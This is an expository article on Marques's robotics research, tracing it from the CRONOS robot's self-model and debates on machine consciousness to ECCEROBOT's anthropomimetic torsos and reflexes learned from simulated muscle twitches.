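Many researchers avoid the problem by taking what Chrisley and colleagues call an "engineering" approach. They would be satisfied with a machine that does the kinds of things humans need consciousness to do. CRONOS would not yet meet even that standard, because people can do far more complicated things than knocking over a bottle, such as driving home, while thinking about something else.

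### Hesslow's imagination without a self-model

Hesslow chaired the session in which Marques spoke, according to Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008). His theory of simulated action and perception had influenced the Essex architecture, but it did not rely on an internal model. If the theory is right, building a robot that imagines need not lead to a self-model, and the workshop argument no longer connects imagination to consciousness.

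Hesslow (2012) illustrated the point in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* with a classic experiment on rats. The rats explored a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right, and found food in both. The experimenters then gave them electric shocks in a different dark box. Back in the maze, the rats went right, although nobody had ever punished them for going left.

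Hesslow uses learned associations alone to explain why the rats behave as if they had consulted a mental map. When a rat starts to turn left, this preparation calls up the sight that usually follows, the dark box. The sight now triggers fear, and the fear stops the turn. This explanation doesn't need a map or, as Hesslow had insisted in 2002, an inner self to run the simulation or judge the result.

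Hesslow also helped to test the idea on a simulated robot in *Internal simulation of perception* (Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow, 2005), which aimed to give the robot an "inner world" without an explicit model of its surroundings. Gamez reports that one part of the robot's neural network turned sensor readings into movements while another learned to predict the next readings. When the researchers "blindfolded" the robot, it steered by its own predictions and behaved much as it did with working sensors, but the activity inside its network was very different. This difference fits poorly with Hesslow's view that imagining something is essentially the same process as perceiving it, though the network was far simpler than a brain.

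One defence of the internal model is that the term can be read broadly. Hesslow quoted Holland and Goodman's suggestion that an internal model may be no more than a pattern of connection strengths that happens to give the right outputs. Hesslow accepted that the learned associations would count as a model in this sense and that the two theories are compatible, but he avoided the word because it seems to explain more than it does. He compared saying that a rat predicts because it has a model to saying that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue".

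That criticism has less force against CRONOS, whose model was a separate program that anyone could inspect. SIMNOS could also calculate the effect of a blow that the robot had never tried, if someone had given it a description of the object. Hesslow's associations can only recombine earlier experiences. In his example, someone who has sat in front of instrument panels and looked out of aircraft windows can imagine flying a plane. A detailed self-model was therefore a sensible engineering choice for CRONOS, though the simpler robot shows that some form of imagination is possible without one.

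In *The inner world of a simple robot*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) argued that there was a prima facie case that a simulating robot has an inner world in the same sense as humans. They added that improving the robot, without introducing new principles, would make this description intuitively reasonable. Anyone who finds it absurd to credit such a simple machine with experience must look for the difference between it and humans somewhere other than in the ability to simulate, which weakens the case for treating imagination as a sign of consciousness.

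### A self-model that leaves out the simulator

Self-reflection is one possible difference. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also spoke in Helsinki, wrote in *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)* (2008) that some participants felt that essentially any machine with a working loop of perception, action and control was conscious. Others thought it would also need a higher level of self-reflection.

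The self-model in CRONOS would not satisfy the second group. SIMNOS represented the robot's arm but not the computer running SIMNOS, so CRONOS could imagine hitting a bottle but could not imagine itself imagining it. Conscious Entities' *Building consciousness* (2017) raises this difficulty for Holland's approach in general. People can picture themselves picturing themselves, and they can think about consciousness, a concept that would be hard to put into a spatial model. The blog also warns that starting with such a model might commit researchers to the wrong path.

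A defender could answer that the model is only a first stage. A programmer could add a record of which actions the robot had simulated and how accurate the predictions were, and the robot could use it to decide when to rely on its simulations. That would be a useful, if limited, form of self-reflection. But the record would be a new component, and nothing in the 2008 experiment suggests that it would emerge from a better simulation of the arm.

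### How the project looked in 2009

In a February 2009 article, Evans-Pughe wrote that the lack of a conscious machine was disappointing, but that it would be unfair to say the CRONOS project had failed. Holland said the team had met no insurmountable engineering problems. Once the robot was running reliably, there would still be "another mountain of engineering work" to develop the structures that make up SIMNOS's "internal ideas of itself". So several months after the workshop, Holland still considered the self-model far from complete.

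The project had produced one attempt to measure consciousness, in a different system from the one Marques was working on. Gamez had built a network of simulated neurons to control the eye movements of SIMNOS. He then applied the theories of Aleksander, Metzinger and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi to it, and each predicted that different parts of the network were conscious. Gamez could not say how conscious those parts were, because nobody had calibrated the measures on people who were awake. These predictions are only as reliable as the theories behind them, and Gamez called the work "extremely early".

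The clearest success was the robot's body, which Holland had built as a means to an end. Holland compared this to sending a rocket to the Moon and discovering Teflon for frying pans. The next project would concentrate on controlling movement and leave consciousness for later.

### What current indicators would make of CRONOS

Researchers now have a more systematic way to ask such questions. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 properties, derived from several scientific theories, as indicators of consciousness in AI systems. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) sets out their method again. An indicator is meant to raise confidence that a system is conscious, not to prove it. The 2023 list rests on the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which Rees questioned.

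CRONOS does best on the embodiment indicator, which requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception or control. SIMNOS did this when it turned a motor command into a predicted picture. The definition doesn't require a physical body, so the robot's bones and tendons do not help it qualify. A modern robot arm that plans with a learned world model would also qualify, and few people would take that as much evidence of experience.

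CRONOS, the robot, meets the indicator for agency only in part. It pursued a goal, but the indicator also requires learning from feedback, which the workshop paper does not report. The indicator for prediction requires prediction to be part of perception, with the system constantly predicting its sensory input and using the errors, whereas CRONOS used its predictions to choose an action before acting.

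The indicators closest to a self-model concern the mind more than the body. One is a model of the system's own attention, which it uses to control what it attends to. Another is the ability to monitor its own perceptions and tell the reliable ones from noise. SIMNOS modelled bones, muscles and a table, and had neither of these indicators.

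## From ECCEROBOT to models of motor development, 2009 onward

After Essex, Marques joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Zurich and worked on ECCEROBOT, the European project that developed CRONOS further from January 2009 to December 2011. The web page *ECCEROBOT* by ETF Robotics, the project's Belgrade partner, names Holland, by then at the University of Sussex, as coordinator. The other partners were the universities of Zurich and Belgrade, the Technical University of Munich, and The Robot Studio, Knight's company in France. A copy of the EU's funding record, also titled *ECCEROBOT*, lists a total cost of €2,999,276, of which the EU contributed €2,334,875.

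CRONOS's formal title had included the words "machine consciousness". *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms*, ECCEROBOT's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, lists the project's goals as building an anthropomimetic robot, characterising its dynamics and controlling it, and using its human-like characteristics "to produce some human-like cognitive features". *ECCEROBOT*, the project page of the Munich partner, TUM, adds that these features were to come from sensory-motor control. Neither description of the goals mentions consciousness. Cognitive features are easier to test than consciousness, because researchers can observe whether a robot reaches for a cup without knowing whether it experiences anything, but neither description specifies which features would count.

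### ECCE1 and the hypothesis behind it

Marques led the paper *ECCE1* (2010), written with Jäntsch and colleagues, on the project's first robot, a reworked version of CRONOS. Their working hypothesis was that conventional engineering severely limits how a robot can interact with its surroundings, and therefore what it can learn about them. They expected a human-like body to lead to human-like interactions and to require a brain-like controller, which would then shape the knowledge the robot acquired.

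The inference from the body to the controller is the doubtful step. A body can be very hard to control and still not require a particular kind of controller, and one of the project's more successful methods adapted a standard technique for industrial robots. The 2010 paper gave the hypothesis as a reason for building the robot but did not test it.

Marques and colleagues named four principles of the human body that they thought a robot needed if it was to help explain human movement:

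1. Tendons move the bones, and there are more actuators than independent ways of moving.
2. Some muscles cross more than one joint. The biceps, for example, bends the elbow but also affects the shoulder.
3. Muscles and tendons are elastic, which protects the body from shocks and makes it safer to touch.
4. Some joints, such as the shoulder, have no clearly defined axis of rotation.

Other robots followed some of these principles. The child-sized iCub had tendons at several joints but no surplus actuators. The Japanese robot Kojiro came closest, with elastic muscles and a complex spine and shoulder, though Marques and colleagues found no mention of muscles that crossed several joints.

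ECCE1 had 43 actuators, or 44 by the project's later count. The team placed small circuit boards around the torso, each handling two actuators, because wiring every actuator and its several sensors to one central computer would have been impractical.

The robot's left shoulder copied human anatomy, with a collarbone and a shoulder blade that muscles and ligaments held in place, while the right was a conventional design with three hinges at right angles. This allowed the two designs to be compared on the same torso, though imperfectly, because the left shoulder had nine actuators and the right had five. The paper reports no results from this comparison, and Marques and colleagues expected the first performance data to come from the next robot, ECCE2.

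ECCE1 also lacked a useful human ability. A person can stiffen an elbow by tensing the muscles on both sides of it, but the robot's rubber cords made this impossible over most of their range because their force rose in proportion to their stretch. Suppose that two cords of stiffness *k* pull on a joint from opposite sides, stretched by *x*₁ and *x*₂. A push moves the joint by a distance *d*, which lengthens the first cord and shortens the second. The net pull is now

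*k*(*x*₁ + *d*) − *k*(*x*₂ − *d*) = *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 2*kd*

The joint therefore resists the push with a force of 2*kd*, however tight the cords were beforehand. If the force of each cord rose with the square of its stretch (*F* = *ax*²), the resistance would be 2*a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)*d*, so tightening both cords would stiffen the joint. Marques and colleagues did not know how much this limitation would matter in practice.

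Friction was a more immediate problem, both in the joints and where tendons rubbed against the body. Teflon surfaces and better motors reduced it on a test rig. ECCE1 also had no force or joint-position sensors, which a controller needs for fast movements.

### What the project achieved

Wittmeier, Alessandro and 15 colleagues, including Marques, published the project's own account, *Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics*, in 2013. They reported building four torsos and developing six approaches to control. The last torso, ECCE4, had 54 actuators, a mobile base and the most detailed spine and shoulders of the series.

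| Approach | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of single actuators | Simulation and a physical actuator | Raised a tendon's force from 2 to 40 newtons in about a third of a second |
| One motor moves the joint while its opponent keeps its tendon taut | One joint, then a system with seven degrees of freedom | Satisfactory, but unsuitable for ball-and-socket joints or muscles that cross several joints |
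| Calculating muscle forces from a model of the skeleton | Simulated arm with 11 muscles | Followed the intended joint angles closely |
| Learning from muscle twitches | Physical pendulum with four actuators | Reaching error generally fell with practice |
| Learning from rewards | Simulated ECCE2 torso | Struck a randomly placed target in 76% of trials |
| Recording the effects of commands and interpolating between them | Simulated arm with seven joints | Ended less than 1 mm from the target along each axis |

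None of the six was evaluated on a complete robot, mainly because the torsos could not measure their own joint angles. The account also reports no architecture that combined the successful methods and no comparison with a conventional robot, although both were original objectives. ECCEROBOT met its first goal, to build the robot, and made progress on the second, to control it. It achieved much less on the third, human-like cognitive features, unless learning to reach counts as one. Wittmeier and colleagues wrote that they had "barely scratched the real potential" of the approach.

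The researchers measured how inaccurate a simulated body can be. They built a model of a robot arm from photographs, laser scans and tests of its parts, then gave the real and simulated arms the same tendon lengths. On average, the simulated elbow was off by 32.9 degrees and the shoulder by 35.7 degrees, enough to make the arm miss most things on a table.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust 99 parameters, including where each muscle attached and how stiff its cord was. For 250 generations, the algorithm made random changes to the parameters and kept the versions that best matched the real arm. The average errors fell to 1.9 and 2.5 degrees. They were about as low in a second set of poses, though each of those lay between two poses the algorithm had already used. The test also covered only arms at rest, so it didn't measure how well the simulation predicted a fast swing.

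### Planning in simulation at Sussex

Work on functional imagination continued in ECCEROBOT as a way to control the robot. CORDIS lists physics-based internal models as one of three approaches the project would assess, alongside classical control theory and sensory-motor strategies. *GPU-Powered Control of a Compliant Humanoid Robot*, a 2010 ECCEROBOT poster by Holland, Alan Diamond and others, describes a plan for a control system that uses such a model. The poster refers readers to Marques and Holland's papers on imagination, but Marques was not one of its authors.

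In the proposed system, sensors in the robot would keep a simulated body in the same posture as the real one. A camera system would build a detailed three-dimensional model of the surroundings and add it to the simulation. Several copies of this simulated world would then test different movements in parallel, each running faster than real time on graphics processors, and the robot would carry out the best movement. The camera system would set the simulator to match the scene, a job that the five components reconstructed from the Essex work had left out.

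The poster gives no results. By 2013 Wittmeier and colleagues could simulate their robot models in real time, but they still described an internal model for prediction and control as a future use. Real-time simulation is also too slow to compare dozens of movements one after another.

### How twitches can produce reflexes

Marques later developed a different approach, in which a robot learns about its body by moving it. The approach is inspired by spontaneous motor activity, the muscle twitches that occur without an external stimulus. Mammals twitch this way before birth and in their sleep throughout life.

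In a simple example from the project's 2013 account, four actuators pulled on a pendulum's rod while a camera tracked its tip in two dimensions. The system made each actuator twitch and recorded which way the tip moved. It could then reach for a target by adjusting two numbers, one for each dimension, instead of four separate motor commands.

In *Self-organization of reflexive behavior from spontaneous motor activity*, Marques, Imtiaz and colleagues (2013) asked whether the same kind of learning could produce reflexes. Marques had by then moved to ETH Zurich, where Iida also worked, but ECCEROBOT helped fund the work. The team simulated two legs that could swing at the hip, each with an iliacus muscle to swing it forward and a gluteus maximus to pull it back. Each muscle had one sensor for length and one for force.

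A program chose a muscle at random, contracted it for one second and waited 20 seconds for the leg to settle before the next twitch. It then calculated a connection *Q*ᵢⱼ between each muscle *i* and each sensor *j*:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = −*η*ᵢⱼ Σₜ *M*ᵢ(*t*) × *Ṡ*ⱼ(*t*)

*M*ᵢ is the command to the muscle, *Ṡ*ⱼ is the rate at which the sensor reading changes, and *η*ᵢⱼ scales the result so that long twitches and large readings do not dominate. The rule is called "anti-Hebbian" because the minus sign reverses the effect of ordinary Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection.

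Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the iliacus contracts with a strength of 1 for three time steps. It shortens by 2 mm at each step, so the sum for its own length sensor is 3 × (1 × −2) = −6, and the minus sign makes the connection +6 before scaling. The gluteus lengthens by 2 mm at each step, which gives a connection of −6 between its length sensor and the iliacus. When the leg later responds to a disturbance, the sensors drive the muscles through these connections, so stretching the iliacus makes it contract, and stretching the gluteus inhibits the iliacus.

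These are two well-known mammalian reflexes, which together make up the stretch reflex. The same rule also produced a third reflex. A twitch raises the force in the muscle, so the connection with the force sensor is negative, and a strong pull tends to reduce the muscle's activity. In the simulation, this third reflex hardly affected the leg's behaviour.

The minus sign makes the reflexes useful. Each twitch shows how a muscle affects the body, and the reversed connection activates that muscle to undo the same kind of change when something else causes it. The rule is therefore well suited to keeping a body steady, but it doesn't provide a goal for movement.

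Marques and colleagues varied the conditions to see what the learning depended on. With four muscles, the rule kept 12 meaningful connections out of a possible 32, and none linked one leg to the other. With eight muscles, it kept 40 out of 128. When outside forces disturbed the legs too often during the twitches, false connections appeared between the legs. This fits the suggestion that the womb and sleep provide good conditions for learning reflexes. Sensor delays did not seriously impair learning until they reached one second, the length of a twitch, when the commands and their effects no longer overlapped.

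One experiment replaced the biological muscles with a model of ECCEROBOT's motors and rubber cords. A relaxed human muscle lengthens easily, but these motors do not turn backwards when pulled, so a twitch on one side also raised the tension on the other. The learning rule therefore added connections that the biological version did not have. The same learning process produced different reflexes in a different body, which modestly supports the hypothesis in the ECCE1 paper, although that hypothesis was about a robot's knowledge of the world rather than its reflexes.

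### From reflexes to hopping

In *From Spontaneous Motor Activity to Coordinated Behaviour*, Marques, Bharadwaj and Iida (2014) then asked whether such reflexes could produce a coordinated movement. They simulated a single leg with a hip, a knee and six muscles, two of which crossed both joints. A vertical guide kept the pelvis upright, so the leg could hop without having to balance.

First came the learning. With gravity switched off, each muscle twitched ten times, and a related rule updated the connections as the leg moved. This "anti-Oja" rule adds a term that keeps the connections from growing without limit. In a standard form, it changes a connection *w* by

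Δ*w* = −*η*(*ms* + *m*²*w*)

where *m* is the muscle's activity, *s* is the sensor's activity and *η* is the learning rate. For steady values of *m* and *s*, the change reaches zero when *w* = −*s*/*m*. In the simulation, the connections for a muscle were already fairly stable after each muscle had twitched once.

The leg had two sensors for each muscle, one for how fast it was stretching and one for how far it had stretched from a chosen length. Six muscles and 12 sensors gave 72 connections. To turn them into movement, the researchers used two gains, which work like volume controls. One gain, *g*₁, scaled all the responses to the speed of stretching, and the other, *g*₂, scaled all the responses to its extent:

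muscle command = *g*₁ × (speed reflexes) + *g*₂ × (length reflexes)

They then switched gravity on, dropped the leg and adjusted the two gains by hand until it hopped steadily. The muscles contracted in response to being stretched, without a program to time them. When the foot landed, the leg bent and stretched the muscles that straighten it, and their reflexes pushed the leg off the ground. In the air it straightened too far, which stretched the opposing muscles, and these pulled it back into position for the next landing. Raising *g*₂ made the hops higher, while raising *g*₁ made them lower.

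Marques and colleagues tried more than 30 random sets of connections and could not get any of them to produce a hop, which is evidence against the objection that almost any set might work with the right gains. They searched for gains by hand, so they may have missed some that worked, but the contrast with the learned reflexes is still striking.

The leg still hopped after the researchers removed the two muscles that crossed both joints, though with larger oscillations. In a harder test, they moved a muscle from the back of the leg to the front. After new twitches, the leg relearned its reflexes without any information about what had changed. The moved muscle's connections to the other muscles changed sign, then returned to their old values when the researchers moved it back. Hopping with the rearranged leg was unstable until they used separate gains for the ground and the air, four in all.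 With the old reflexes, even four gains produced only a few hops.

### What the model shows about animals

These simulations show that twitches contain enough information to organize some reflexes, but they can't show that animals use it, as Marques and colleagues acknowledged. The best biological evidence they had came from an earlier experiment by Per Petersson and colleagues on the withdrawal reflex, which pulls a limb away from something painful. Altering the sensations that accompanied twitches during sleep changed the reflex.

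Marques and colleagues at first thought that learning from twitches might create reflex circuits from nothing, but the timing of development counts against this. In chicks, sensory fibres from the muscles start to connect to the motor neurons around the seventh day in the egg, and coordinated patterns of muscle activity are visible by the ninth, which leaves little time for learning. The researchers came to favour the view that specific patterns of spontaneous motor activity first lay down rough circuits, which learning from experience then adjusts to fit the individual body.

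Animals can also produce some coordinated movements without sensation from their limbs, whereas the simulated leg could do nothing without its sensors. Marques and colleagues suggested that sensation may be necessary for learning a movement even if an adult can later perform it without feedback, but they did not test this with their model.

Henrik Jörntell, Jonas Enander and Gerald Loeb have since modelled how strong, spontaneous contractions in the foetus could wire the spinal circuits that coordinate muscles, as USC Viterbi's *How Does the Nervous System Develop?* (2022) describes. In their account, the brain can then use those circuits to learn graceful voluntary movements.

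### Learned reflexes compared with functional imagination

Marques's two approaches both give a machine information about its own body, but in different forms. SIMNOS, a hand-built forward model, predicted the results of commands, whereas the learned connections run from sensations to muscle commands. Each connection records how a muscle affects a sensor, so the connections could in principle support crude predictions. But Marques and colleagues used them only to drive the muscles, and contrasted this with other work that used similar correlations for perception or prediction.

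The hopping leg therefore has no functional imagination. It never simulates a hop before making one, and it cannot represent a bottle, compare two plans or detect that a plan would fail. CRONOS could do all of this to some degree because its builders had modelled its body and surroundings in SIMNOS. The leg's advantage is that it can update its reflexes when its body changes, whereas SIMNOS could not update its model.

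Reflexes could provide the short list of actions that functional imagination needs, because they reduce the choice to a few gains. A planner that tried ten values for each of two gains would have only 100 candidates to simulate. It would also replace the person who tuned the hopping leg. Marques and colleagues hoped to automate this tuning but did not propose using functional imagination to do it.

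Neither reflex paper discusses consciousness, and in the ECCE1 paper the word appears only in the title of a reference. In his published work, Marques had moved from the question of whether a robot with a self-model might be closer to consciousness to the question of how a body learns to coordinate its muscles. In 2013 he and Iida published a review of twitching, "from sleeping rats to robots", with the neuroscientist Mark Blumberg. He was still at ETH Zurich when the hopping paper appeared in July 2014.
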